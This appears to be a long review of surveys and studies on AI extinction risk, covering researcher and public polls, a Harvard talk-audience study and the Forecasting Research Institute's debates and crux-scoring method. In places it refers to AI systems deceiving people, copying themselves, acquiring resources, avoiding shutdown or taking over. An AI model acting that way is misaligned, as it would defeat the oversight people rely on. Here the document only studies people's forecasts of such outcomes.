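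Small changes in wording had large effects. A second group in Grace's survey gave the probability that human *inability to control* advanced AI would cause extinction or disempowerment, and their median was 10 per cent, twice that of the first group. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could lead to that outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Estimates of timing also depended on wording. Respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every *task* by 2047, but an even chance of being able to take over every *occupation* only by 2116. People who named a year for a given probability put the first milestone 17 years away, while people who named a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

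The most extreme case comes from a 2023 study of college graduates, which both Grace's paper and the FAQ discuss. Some of the graduates first saw examples of low probabilities, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were lower by a factor of nearly a million. Grace doubts that AI researchers would be so easily swayed, since someone who meant one in a million would be more likely to write 0 or 1 per cent than 5. This is plausible, but no one has tried the same examples on AI researchers.

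Grace also concedes that the extinction question covers outcomes other than extinction. Some respondents who wrote comments had other disasters in mind, and "permanent and severe disempowerment" could describe a world in which everyone is alive but machines make all the important decisions. So two researchers who both answered 5 per cent may have been estimating the chances of quite different futures.

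## What the public believes and what changes its mind

The American public is less dismissive of superintelligence than the many published commentators who ridicule the idea and, by some measures, more alarmed than AI researchers. The median researcher in the largest survey put the risk of extinction or something comparably bad at 5 per cent. In polls from 2025 and 2026, between half and two-thirds of Americans expected AI to surpass people, and between 45 and 73 per cent were worried that it could end humanity. Yet only a few per cent of voters name AI as one of their main political concerns.

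News reports often fail to distinguish between expecting superintelligence, worrying about it and treating it as a political priority. Kurzweil, for example, expects it and looks forward to it. People can also worry about it while thinking it unlikely, or think it likely but still vote based on food prices.

### Does the public expect AI to surpass people?

The polling firm YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults, between 31 March and 2 April, how likely AI was to "eventually become more intelligent than people". Ten per cent answered that it already is, 20 per cent thought it very likely and 24 per cent somewhat likely. Together these groups were twice as large as the 27 per cent who thought it unlikely. The other 19 per cent weren't sure.

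A survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, used a definition closer to superintelligence. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports interviews with 2,000 adults in September and October 2025 about "superhuman AI", defined as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. About 67 per cent thought someone would develop it, and 23 per cent thought technical obstacles or governments would prevent it. But respondents had just read a description that named companies trying to build such systems, which probably made development seem more likely.

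Respondents read in the same description that many AI researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. But they expected superhuman AI to take much longer than expert-level AI, and few thought that one would quickly lead to the other. The public's doubts about a fast intelligence explosion are more convincing because respondents still held them after reading a text that argued for one.

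YouGov's respondents also expected little change soon. They compared AI with professionals at various tasks, both as of spring 2026 and as they expected the comparison to look a decade later.

| Task | AI is better now | AI will be better in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
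| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |
| Running a business | 12% | 14% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 10% | 13% |

No more than half of respondents expected AI to beat professionals within ten years at any one of the 22 tasks on the list. Some respondents may have repeated their first answer, since the two lists were nearly identical. Even so, these figures are hard to reconcile with a widespread belief that superintelligence is near. Much of the public seems to hold roughly the position that Chalmers took in 2010, that AI will surpass people someday but probably not soon.

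In July 2026, YouGov (2026) found that Americans who used AI a lot were more likely to rate it above humans, both on questions requiring complex reasoning and on those requiring creativity. They may use it a lot because they already thought highly of it. Among all Americans, 33 per cent thought AI was better than humans at questions requiring complex reasoning, while 28 per cent thought it was worse. For questions requiring creativity, 25 per cent thought it was better and 37 per cent thought it was worse.

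### How many people fear extinction?

Within about a year, four polls produced figures ranging from 27 to 73 per cent. The highest comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The lowest comes from a survey of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, which Jain (2026) describes in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. The spring YouGov survey and a Yahoo/YouGov poll reported by the technology site Android Central fall between them.

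| Poll | What respondents considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Whether future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | Whether "AI will destroy humanity" | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | Whether AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
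| Jain, May–June 2026 | Whether humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |

The first and third questions both measure worry, but their results are 28 points apart. One reason is that the phrase "could potentially" covers even unlikely threats to human survival, so a person who puts the danger at one in a hundred can reasonably be concerned. Another is that 18 per cent of YouGov's respondents chose "not sure", while only about 2 per cent of Quinnipiac's gave no answer. Excluding these people from both polls raises YouGov's figure to 54 per cent and Quinnipiac's to about 74, which removes less than a third of the gap. The rest could come from the wording, the different samples, or the months between the polls. Quinnipiac's poll followed a series of public warnings about rogue AI agents.

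In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) interprets the 73 per cent as the share of Americans who believe there is a risk that AI could threaten human survival. That is fair if "a risk" means any risk at all, but it doesn't mean that 73 per cent expect a catastrophe. In Jain's poll, only 27 per cent called extinction likely. The gap suggests that many people worry about an outcome they don't expect, which Price recommends when the stakes are high enough.

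Even answers about likelihood are hard to interpret without a comparison. An older YouGov poll listed nine possible causes of human extinction, and 44 per cent of respondents thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. In the same poll, 70 per cent gave that answer about nuclear weapons, 62 per cent about an act of God and 25 per cent about an alien invasion. Many people evidently use "somewhat likely" for things they consider conceivable, which is a much weaker claim than a forecaster's estimate of a 44 per cent chance that AI will end the world.

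In another 2026 poll by YouGov, 41 per cent were concerned that *a technology* would end the human race. That figure should be at least as high as the 45 per cent who were concerned about AI alone, because the question also covers technologies such as nuclear weapons. The gap is small enough to be chance, but it may mean that some people worry about AI mainly when a pollster mentions it. People who had worked in the technology industry were about as likely to be concerned (43 per cent) as everyone else.

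An Android Central article on the Yahoo/YouGov poll dismissed the public's fear, arguing that regular people "don't fully understand" AI, that companies want them to find it magical, and that machinery is not intelligent. Many published critics have reacted similarly, but more than half of the poll's respondents disagreed with this view of the danger.

### Worry without priority

Jain's survey, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026, also asked voters to name their top two issues. Only 6 per cent chose AI. A quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

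In those figures, the two answers had little to do with each other. If 27 per cent thought extinction likely and 25 per cent thought so without prioritizing AI, only about 2 per cent both thought extinction likely and prioritized AI, or roughly 7 per cent of those who thought extinction likely. Among everyone else, about 4 in 73, or 5 per cent, chose AI as a top issue. Because the figures are rounded to whole percentages, the two rates could easily be equal. Most of the voters who prioritized AI must have had other reasons, such as jobs.

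Respondents seem more concerned about AI when they can rate it on its own. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But about as many felt the same about protecting workers, and most also rated economic growth and the environment as highly important. Respondents can rate every goal as very important, but if they have to choose two issues, they must leave others out, as governments must when they decide what to work on.

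Distance may also explain some of the gap. In the spring YouGov survey, 61 per cent thought AI would affect society a lot, but only 19 per cent thought it would affect their own lives a lot. A voter who expects extinction in the distant future might still care more about next year's rent. Jain concludes that almost nobody seems too concerned. Another possible reason for the gap is that voters don't know what they or a politician could do about the risk.

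People do support restrictions when pollsters suggest them. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and only 9 per cent opposed this. When asked what companies should do next, 47 per cent wanted them to slow down and 30 per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development without stopping it. Advocates of regulation therefore have broad support, but these polls don't show that politicians who ignore it would lose many votes.

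### One sentence, three samples

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk gives a rare chance to compare different groups' answers to the same words. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* brings together three sets of results:

- In July 2023, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement, in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute.
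- In 2024, about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed, in a survey by their student association.
- In March 2026, 93 per cent of 89 people who had come to a Harvard book talk about AI and extinction agreed, before they heard the talk.

With 273 students, the margin of error is about six points, so chance can't explain differences this large. The undergraduates may have been more skeptical because of their age, their education or the people they talk to, and students who answer a student association's survey may not be typical of Harvard. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject. A headline saying "70 per cent agree" or "only 40 per cent agree" would be accurate, but neither figure measures public opinion in general.

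Pollsters also ask only whether people agree with the statement. Survey researchers have long known that people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements, especially if they haven't thought about the subject. Agreement that extinction risk should be "a global priority" is therefore consistent with Jain's finding that 6 per cent of voters would put AI among their own top two priorities.

Poll results also depend on how pollsters find their respondents. Roser compared only surveys that recruit people at random, and left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join. As a warning, he cites an opt-in poll in which 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3 per cent agreed. YouGov also uses an opt-in panel, and although it weights the results to match the population, weighting can't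 correct for people who click without reading. Questions about unusual beliefs are particularly vulnerable, because careless answers can make up much of the apparent agreement.

Some findings barely change with the method, including the share of Americans who think AI is advancing too quickly. Pew's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, from February 2026, put that share at 63 per cent, while 19 per cent thought the pace about right, 2 per cent thought it too slow and 16 per cent weren't sure. AP-NORC, the polling centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute NORC, asked 2,140 adults a similar question in late September. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 per cent thought development too fast, 8 per cent thought it too slow and most of the rest were content with the pace. Hardly anyone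 in the second poll gave no opinion. People who would have chosen "not sure" in the first poll apparently chose "about right" or "too slow" in the second.

Roser's five surveys also agree that more Americans are negative than positive about AI in general, though they asked in different ways about excitement, harm and effects on society. Offering a middle answer mostly reduced the number of enthusiasts. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited, 37 per cent felt both equally, and 9 per cent were more excited. Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 34 per cent said more good while 55 per cent said more harm. But disliking AI is different from believing in superintelligence, and someone who thinks chatbots are useless and waste electricity would count as negative in all of these polls.

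In 2024, Pew also put its question about excitement to about a thousand American AI experts. Of these, 47 per cent were more excited than concerned and 15 per cent were more concerned than excited. Among the public that year, the figures were 11 and 51 per cent. The gap makes it hard to argue that public concern simply repeats what experts think. It doesn't settle who was right, since experts also benefit more from AI's success.

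These results are mostly American. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Gallup found something similar and called it the "Paradox of the Worried West". *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that wealthy countries with many daily users of AI tended to fear the future more, so familiarity with AI evidently doesn't reassure people by itself.

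### Whose opinions have changed since 2021

Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) gives the longest series of comparable answers. The share of Americans more concerned than excited was 37 per cent in 2021, 38 in 2022, 52 in 2023, 51 in 2024, 50 in 2025 and 52 in 2026. Almost all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT introduced the public to language models. Concern then stayed level for three years, while AI improved greatly and warnings about it became more frequent.

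The public seems to have reacted to encountering the technology, and much less to later arguments or technical results. The data can't prove this, because the extinction statement and much other news also appeared in 2023. A flat total can also hide groups moving in opposite directions. The pattern is somewhat different in Gallup's yearly survey with Bentley University, where attitudes improved for two years and then declined in 2026. Gallup (2026) describes the decline as especially pronounced among young adults.

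Worry about extinction has a similar history. In November 2023, 43 per cent of Americans told YouGov (2023) that they were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 45 per cent in spring 2026. But YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that concern among liberals rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while among conservatives it barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent.

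Political loyalty is a more likely explanation for the divergence than new evidence about AI, which would probably have caused at least some rise among conservatives too, since they saw the same systems as liberals. President Trump opposed slowing AI down, for fear of losing ground to China, and voters often adopt the positions of politicians they trust. The parties also differ on the pace of development. A poll by YouGov (2026) at the end of May found that 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76 and 54 per cent. The gap may not have grown as much as these figures suggest, because the two pollsters used different methods. Majorities of both parties still gave the same answer. If the gap keeps growing, advocates and critics will find it harder to persuade people whose party has already taken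 a side.

Knowledge of AI is also correlated with concern about it, but the direction depends on how researchers measure knowledge. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI can already do, and 79 per cent of high scorers thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of low scorers. But some questions were about whether AI can deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. Someone who already thinks AI is dangerous is likely to guess those answers correctly, so the test partly measured concern as well as knowledge. People who described themselves as having advanced or expert knowledge were unusually unconcerned, and 46 per cent of them supported unrestricted development.

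### A Harvard audience before and after a talk

Opinion polls rarely record people changing their minds. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, tried to do so on 11 March 2026. Soares gave a talk of about 13 minutes summarizing the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and others, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

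Audience members answered the same anonymous questions before and after. The main one was Grace and colleagues' question about extinction or disempowerment, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. That instruction probably raised the estimates. Respondents chose one of seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 per cent.

Among the 89 people whom Kestin and Soares could match, the mean answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of these people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The median rose from the 40–60 range to the 60–80 range (50 to 70 per cent at the midpoints), which makes the effect look larger than it was, because a median can jump a whole range when a few people near the middle move.

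How much they had already heard about the subject made a large difference.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

All four groups had started with similar estimates, so the experts could have changed theirs as much as the newcomers did. Bayes' rule offers a simple explanation for why they didn't. An argument should change the estimate of someone who hasn't heard it, but someone who heard it years ago has already taken it into account. If so, the experts' lack of movement isn't a sign of stubbornness, and a public debate between two well-read opponents is unlikely to change either one's mind.

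Newcomers may also be easier to influence for reasons unrelated to the quality of the arguments. They answered the same questions again just after listening to a confident speaker, in a room full of people who had come to hear him. Some may have guessed what the organizers hoped for. Within an hour, the audience's average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, with the biggest increase among people who knew little beforehand.

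Only ten people described themselves as experts, and two of them lowered their estimates, which could easily be chance. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate some of the counterarguments, such as the argument that language models might understand human values well because they learn from human writing. That is possible, but nobody asked the two why they lowered their estimates.

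The study has larger weaknesses, several of which its authors acknowledge. The audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and half of them already put the risk at around 50 per cent or higher. The matched group includes only half of the about 180 people who came, and it leaves out anyone who walked out unconvinced. The speaker and the moderator also designed and wrote up the study. The second survey came straight after the discussion, so the new estimates may not have lasted.

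The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison group. A better experiment would randomly assign people to hear Soares, an equally able critic, or a talk on another subject, and would question them again months later. If newcomers became more worried after hearing Soares and less worried after hearing the critic, that would suggest they tend to follow whoever speaks to them first. This would matter a great deal for how the two sides recruit, but it would not be evidence that either side's arguments are sound. The closest thing to such a test is Field's small experiment on AI researchers, in which randomly assigned short texts barely changed anyone's concern.

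### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023, critics argued in print that warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI does now. If they are right, people who hear such warnings should care less about that harm. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this prediction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in the journal PNAS in 2025.

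Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose the analysis afterwards. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits, and then said how much various dangers of AI worried them. Because the headlines were assigned at random, Hoes and Gilardi, unlike Kestin and Soares, could attribute differences between the groups to what they had read.

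The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Whatever they had read, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones.

Polls support that last finding. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 63 per cent were very concerned about misleading deepfakes, 54 per cent about the erosion of privacy and 45 per cent about the replacement of jobs, but only 18 per cent about the end of the human race. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52 per cent worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about AI agents doing so on their own. After three years of prominent warnings about extinction, the public still worries more about the dangers that critics of those warnings want it to focus on.

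This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that readers have a fixed supply of worry and extinction uses it up. It is weaker evidence about a more careful version, because reading a few headlines once is unlike following the news for years, during which an editor who runs a story on extinction may drop one on biased software. Participants also rated their concerns, and AP-NORC's results show that people can rate everything as important. A harder test would make participants divide a budget among different dangers, or pick two for Congress to deal with.

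O'Shaughnessy's argument was about governments. Hoes and Gilardi's participants were members of the public, so their answers neither support nor weaken that argument. Testing it would require different data, such as what legislators and regulators worked on before and after the warnings of 2023.

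## What happened when the two sides were made to work together

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice had people with opposing views of AI risk work together for weeks or months and recorded how their forecasts changed. Both times, the gap between the two sides' forecasts barely narrowed.

### The 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Superforecasters and experts estimated the chances that AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other dangers would devastate humanity by 2100. The experts included published AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and people who study existential risk at think tanks. Participants first made forecasts alone, then compared arguments in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then worked in mixed teams, and finally read what another team had written. The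 organizers rewarded both groups for persuasive arguments.

These were the median forecasts for AI:

| By 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) found that the experts and the superforecasters did not persuade each other much. The experts gave higher estimates for every cause of extinction, but the difference was much larger for AI. The two groups were closer on near-term progress. The experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters in 2035.

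Readers suggested several reasons for the lack of movement. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Another blogger, Damien Laird, noticed that the teams posted fewer comments as the months went by. Peter McCluskey, who took part, saw nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also blamed himself for not being ready to argue with smart people who thought recent advances were hype. He had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, that he had mostly forgotten such people existed.

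### Eleven skeptics and eleven concerned participants

Rosenberg and colleagues designed a second study, held in April and May 2023, to test such explanations. It was an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which people who disagree try to find or run tests that both sides accept. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis*.

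The 11 skeptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the organizers expected each of them to put the chance of catastrophe above 10 per cent. Both groups forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as humanity either dying out or collapsing for at least a million years to fewer than a million people or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. An AI takeover of the planet that left billions of people alive and reasonably prosperous would not count.

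The participants argued on a private forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which the two summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in on the forum when an exchange became combative.

| | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
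| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their forecasts and nobody raised theirs. Five skeptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, while a sixth increase only corrected a typing error. This is how the skeptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell.

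Much of this movement had little to do with the discussions. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited the response of policymakers or the public, or the prospect of regulation. One of them went from 60 per cent to 30. Of the other three, one had learned that humans' record of driving related species extinct was less bleak than expected, one had come to think an AI might take over without wiping people out, and one gave no reason. Rosenberg and colleagues had no comparison group that followed the news that spring without joining the discussions, so they can't tell how much the forecasts would have changed anyway.

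One skeptic revised a forecast after noticing an inconsistency in it. The skeptic had put the chance that the next seven years would change the forecast at about 50 per cent, and said any change would almost certainly be upwards. Someone who expects to raise a forecast later already has a reason to raise it now. The skeptic raised it tenfold, and later tenfold again, to one in a million.

The choice of participants limits what the study can show. There were only 22, and the organizers looked for people whose forecasts were either below 1 per cent or above 10. Four participants' first forecasts fell in between, but the organizers were not looking for people like the median AI researcher in Grace and colleagues' survey, whose forecast was 5 per cent. Most of the concerned participants came through one community. Recruitment began with names from the staff of Open Philanthropy, a foundation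 that has spent heavily on AI safety and also paid for the study. Other people worried about AI might have argued differently or changed their forecasts more. The funding is a smaller problem than it looks, because the result does not favour the funder. The people and readings that its staff recommended barely changed the skeptics' forecasts.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap:

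- The two groups had not engaged with each other's arguments, or did not understand them.
- They expected different things to happen by 2030.
- They expected different things to happen in the longer run.
- They disagreed about matters that go beyond AI, such as what counts as good evidence.

### Did they understand each other?

At the end of the project, everyone listed the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants reproduced the skeptics' case almost point for point. They wrote that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is very hard, that the arguments for the risk are mostly theoretical, and that people have controlled dangerous technologies before. The skeptics reproduced the concerned participants' case nearly as well. They wrote that progress had been faster than expected, that nobody knew how to align AI with human goals, that history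 is a poor guide to unprecedented events, and that competition would make developers careless.

The skeptics' version of the concerned case left out any argument that *survival* would require many things to go right. A commenter on the institute's Effective Altruism Forum summary pointed out that the concerned group's own list began with this argument. The omission was significant because the argument reverses the skeptics' own reasoning about long chains of events.

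Rosenberg and colleagues call the results "moderate evidence" against misunderstanding in one part of their report and "strong evidence" in another. "Moderate" seems right, because they themselves judged how closely the lists resembled each other and didn't ask participants whether the other side had understood them. Some participants volunteered that it hadn't. In a stricter test, each side would have tried to tell real statements of its position from the other side's imitations.

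The study is better evidence on whether skeptics doubt the danger because they haven't read about it, which Field suggested was true of AI researchers. These skeptics read Holden Karnofsky's essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history, and most attended sessions where they could question specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. They worked on the project for a median of 80 hours, and their median forecast rose by 0.02 percentage points. Ignorance of the arguments can't explain their views, though it might explain the views of people who have read less.

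The concerned group worked fewer hours than the skeptics, a median of 31, partly because the organizers had given the skeptics extra reading and partly because the skeptics chose to spend longer on their forecasts. The study was therefore a much more thorough test of whether hearing the case for concern changes skeptics' minds than of whether hearing the skeptics' case changes the minds of concerned people. Relations were mostly good. Seven skeptics said they were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied, while six concerned participants were satisfied and three weren't.

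### How to score a crux

If the two sides disagree because they expect different things in the next few years, they should be able to name an event that would bring their views closer. Participants and staff proposed about 250 candidate events. The organizers turned the best into 33 questions, which participants spent about ten minutes each answering, and set aside about an hour for each of four questions. All but one would resolve by about 2030.

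A good crux must have a realistic chance of changing people's forecasts. A rogue AI that killed a million people would alarm almost everyone, but if nobody thinks this will happen by 2030, waiting to see whether it does will teach them very little. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore weighted each change in a forecast by the probability of the event that would cause it.

The following example is invented. A concerned person and a skeptic are considering a warning sign that may or may not appear by 2030.

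| | Concerned person | Skeptic | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the sign appears | 40% | 5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe, as of now | 20% | 0.12% | 19.88 |
| Chance of catastrophe if the sign appears | 32% | 1.45% | 30.55 |
| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 12% | 0.05% | 11.95 |

Both people are consistent, because each one's two possible later forecasts, weighted by probability, average to the present one. The calculation is 0.4 × 32 + 0.6 × 12 = 20 for the concerned person and 0.05 × 1.45 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.12 for the skeptic.

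If the sign appears, both become more worried and the gap *widens* to about 31 points. If it doesn't, the gap narrows to about 12. The expected gap depends on how likely the sign is, which the two disagree about. Rosenberg and colleagues compromise by taking the geometric mean of the two people's odds, which here gives a probability of about 15.8 per cent. The expected gap is then

0.158 × 30.55 + 0.842 × 11.95 ≈ 14.9 points,

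or about a quarter less than now.

This expected reduction comes entirely from their disagreement about how likely the sign is. Suppose the skeptic also thought it 40 per cent likely, and still put the risk at 1.45 per cent with the sign and 0.05 per cent without it. To be consistent, the skeptic's present forecast would have to be 0.61 per cent. The gap would be 19.39 points now, and the expected gap in 2030 would be the same (0.4 × 30.55 + 0.6 × 11.95 = 19.39). The actual gap would still widen or narrow in 2030, but neither person could expect in advance that it would shrink.

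Each person also expects their own forecast to stay the same, on average, and the other's to move closer to it. The concerned person thinks the sign is fairly likely, so they expect the skeptic's forecast to rise, on average, from 0.12 to 0.61 per cent. The skeptic thinks it is unlikely, so they expect the concerned person's forecast to fall, on average, from 20 to 13 per cent.

The study's actual scores use logarithms, so a change from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent can count for more than one from 15 to 18 per cent. On that scale, the invented sign would close about 31 per cent of the disagreement. A separate score measures how much one person expects to learn from the sign, as a share of what they would learn from being told for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. That share is about 6 per cent for the concerned person and about 15 per cent for the skeptic.

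### What the real cruxes were worth

The best real crux was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organization would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In the pair of participants in the middle of the ranking, the skeptic's forecast was 0.2 per cent and the concerned participant's was 22.9 per cent, a gap of 22.7 points. The gap would grow to about 30 points if testers found these abilities and shrink to about 19 if they didn't. The expected gap was 21.5 points, which would close about 5 per cent of the disagreement.

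The pair would therefore be more likely to converge after several uneventful years than after a dramatic discovery. In most pairs, the skeptic's estimate would stay near 0.2 per cent whatever happened, and nearly all the change would be in the concerned participant's estimate.

At the start, the two groups' median forecasts of catastrophe were 25 and 0.1 per cent. Their median answers to some of the other questions show why they did no better.

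| Event by 2030 | How likely: concerned | How likely: skeptics | Catastrophe if it happens: concerned | Catastrophe if it happens: skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find the three dangerous abilities | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their own estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
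| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| AI solves one of several famous open problems in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.1% |

Both groups cared about the opinions of people they trusted, but otherwise they cared about different things. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about whether researchers were learning to control AI. The skeptics wanted to know whether new technologies could kill everyone and whether AI systems were really seeking power. An advocate could present excellent evidence that alignment is harder than expected without persuading a skeptic, because the skeptic doubted that an AI could kill eight billion people.

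Many popular topics were nearly useless as cruxes. The skeptics thought an AI solution to a famous mathematical problem was twice as likely as the concerned group did, but neither group expected such a solution to change their estimates of the risk of catastrophe much. The median member of each group expected to learn nothing from whether American economic growth sped up, whether AI wrote academic articles and popular apps by itself, or whether the American government made companies test AI systems before deploying them.

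Some evidence would push the groups further apart. If the five safety researchers do not become less worried by 2030, one concerned participant's estimate would rise from 30 per cent to about 34, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question would ignore the researchers' opinions either way. Both groups thought the researchers were unlikely to become less worried, so they should expect the answer to this question to widen the gap.

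The one question with a later deadline was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in a single year by 2070. The concerned group's median probability was 43 per cent and the skeptics' was 2 per cent, and every skeptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. But participants also disagreed about what such growth would mean, which limited the question's value as a crux. Ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some reasoned that an economy growing that fast must contain AI powerful enough to be dangerous, while others reasoned that if such AI was doing so much useful work, people must have found a way to control it.

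Even the strongest crux divided the concerned group. Some thought finding dangerous abilities would mean there was less time left. Others thought it would be reassuring, because it would show that the tests worked and might prompt governments to act. These opinions roughly cancelled out, so the group's median in the table stays at 25 per cent.

Rosenberg and colleagues offer several reasons why no question did better. The years to 2030 are a small part of the time to 2100. People may also imagine different events when they read the same question. When asked about an AI that resists shutdown, a worried person may picture a machine defying governments, while a skeptic pictures a harmless case that only technically qualifies. The skeptics' low forecasts also leave little room for large expected changes. Someone whose forecast is 0.1 per cent can't consistently give more than a 10 per cent chance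 of it ever rising to 1 per cent, because 10 per cent of 1 per cent is 0.1 per cent.

Researchers in other fields have the same trouble finding a shared test. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports part of an adversarial collaboration on theories of consciousness, explains that looking for experiments on which every theory makes a prediction can lead to tests of something peripheral. Questions about AI that both sides can answer by 2030 may likewise be peripheral to their main disagreement.

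When Rosenberg and colleagues resampled their data to imitate other groups of 11, they found that the order in which the scores ranked most questions was largely noise, especially among the skeptics. Forecasts also changed when people had more time to think. In ten-minute forecasts, the concerned group's median risk rose to 37 per cent if AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030. When they spent an hour on nearly the same question, it fell to 17 per cent. People also don't necessarily know what would change their minds. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but several lowered them during the project because politicians had started paying attention.

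The 5 per cent figure is therefore a rough estimate for one question. Several events together might have a larger effect, but nobody asked participants about combinations. The figure is still good evidence that no single obvious fact about the next few years would settle the disagreement between the two groups.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 per cent among the skeptics and 88 per cent in the concerned group. Unlike the published critics who call AI glorified autocomplete, these skeptics expected very powerful AI within the century, but they doubted that it would destroy humanity so soon.

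A participant suggested asking about a wider range of bad outcomes over a longer period. The resulting survey asked about AI causing extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in typical human well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
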